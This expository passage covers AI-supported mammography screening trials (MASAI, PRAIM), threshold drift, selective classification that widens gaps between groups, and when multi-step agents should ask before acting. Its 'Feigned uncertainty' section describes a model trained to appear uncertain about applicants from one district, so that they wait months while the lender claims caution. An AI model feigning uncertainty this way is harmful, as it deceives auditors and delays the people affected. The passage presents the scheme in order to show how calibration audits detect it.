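The Swedish trial, MASAI, did use the zones to decide how many radiologists read each examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw every score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious regions after a first reading without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

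Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the cancers found and the work involved:

| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818, not randomized | 105,915, randomized |
| What the zones changed | what radiologists saw | how many radiologists read the images, and what they saw |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
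| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |
| Workload | less time on "normal" examinations | 44.2% fewer readings |

Finding more cancers at screening is only useful if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set for calling AI-supported screening no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

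This is strong evidence that routing by risk can save experts a lot of time without more missed cancers, but weaker evidence about why detection rose. Reading 90% of examinations once instead of twice is very unlikely to have helped radiologists find more cancers, so the gain probably came from the scores, the marks, or the advice to recall the top 1%, all of which they saw on the screen. The trial tested these together, so their separate effects are unknown.

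Neither study compared zones with displayed probabilities, because the control groups had no AI output. MASAI's ten-level score only ranks examinations, so it isn't a probability of cancer, but a radiologist could use it as one if they knew the cancer rate at each level. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives such rates for a three-category version of the same system, Transpara. The vendor expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations at low risk, 4 at intermediate risk and 167 at elevated risk, so even in the highest category five women in six would not have cancer.

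The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other prospective studies, in one of which AI replaced a radiologist, but advises against using the pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. A hospital can't use that figure to determine which way of using zones is best.

Hospitals also have to keep checking the thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography system on live cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from the earlier test data that the thresholds needed adjusting. A software update can have a similar effect. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of one system gave the top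 score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. That is an improvement, but a score of 9 no longer means quite what it did in the older version.

### Unequal errors and unequal waiting

Routing can help on average but still harm some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy on the cases they answered rose on all five datasets. On one text task, when the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% for the worst, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

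Abstaining can make a model less accurate on some groups of patients when the model relies on a shortcut. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet, and it can be confident about those mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 such patients, and its confidence is above the threshold for 30 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on the other 45, its accuracy on the patients it still classifies falls from 60% to about 55%, and no doctor reviews the 25 confident errors.

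As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for all of them. The method requires group labels during training, which developers often lack. Showing probabilities instead of marks would not help by itself, because the probabilities for the neglected group are also wrong. Trials by Cresswell and colleagues showed that conformal sets can widen gaps between groups too.

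Groups can also differ in how often they have to wait. Suppose a fifth of the cases come from a group on which the system is indeterminate 30% of the time, compared with 7.5% for everyone else. The overall share is 12%, as in the capacity example, but half of the queue comes from that group. If the queue is a day long, members of the group are four times as likely as others to wait a day. Whether that is unfair depends on how the review affects them. A slower but better decision may suit a patient, while an honest borrower with an urgent bill may lose the loan.

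### Feigned uncertainty

A provider could also create such delays on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues warned in 2025 that an institution could train a model to appear uncertain about people it would rather not serve, while the model stays accurate for everyone. A lender's system might give applicants from one district a 60% chance of repaying when 90% of them would repay. If applications scoring below 70% go to a manual review that takes two months, all of these applicants have to wait, and the lender can describe the delay as caution without having refused anyone.

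An auditor can detect the deception from the probabilities. If 180 of 200 applicants with a stated 60% chance repay their loans, the system is far too pessimistic about them, and a calibration check on that district will reveal it. Rabanser and colleagues propose this kind of check on a reference set of cases. If the system gave only marks, an auditor would first have to make it answer the cases it declined. Requiring providers to record the probability therefore makes abuse easier to detect, even if the overseer sees only the mark.

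The reference set must include the people concerned. If the lender never lends in the district, it has no repayments to compare with its forecasts, and an auditor would need records from other lenders. A simpler safeguard is to publish, for each district, how long deferred applications wait and how many end in approval.

### Agents that stop and ask

An AI agent that carries out a task in many steps can defer partway through by asking what an instruction means or requesting permission for the next step. An agent that takes 20 steps and has a 5% chance of stopping to ask at each will ask one question per task on average and interrupt 64% of its tasks. At 500 tasks a day and three minutes per answer, people would spend 25 hours a day answering.

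A single confidence threshold for all of an agent's steps would be a poor way to reduce this. Suppose that asking a person counts as a loss of 2, including the delay, and that the person always answers correctly. If wrongly deleting a database counts as a loss of 100, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. If choosing the wrong file name counts as a loss of 5, it should ask only above 40%. With one threshold for both, the agent would ask about file names too often or delete databases without asking when the risk is too high. The loss from asking also varies. A question at six in the evening may stop the work until nine the next morning, unless the agent can continue with another part of the task.

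Chatrath and colleagues distinguish agents that ask questions midway from those that finish and then defer. Agents that ask midway are harder to evaluate. In the researchers' audits of patient records, the agent completed its work before anyone decided whether to review it, so they could test many review policies on the same saved runs. If an agent asks a question at step 3, its later steps depend on the answer, and evaluators can't tell from a saved run without the question what would have happened. They must run the agent with people or simulate people's answers. The review rates from the patient-record audits therefore don't indicate how often an agent should stop midway.

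People's answers also need checking. If nearly every request for permission deserves a "yes", people may start approving requests without reading them, much as operators stop responding to alarms that are usually false. A company can watch for this by recording how often an answer changes what the agent does, and by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful reader would refuse. When the agent asks what a person meant, it can list the possible interpretations with a probability for each, so that the person can see what is undecided and correct the list if it leaves out what they intended.
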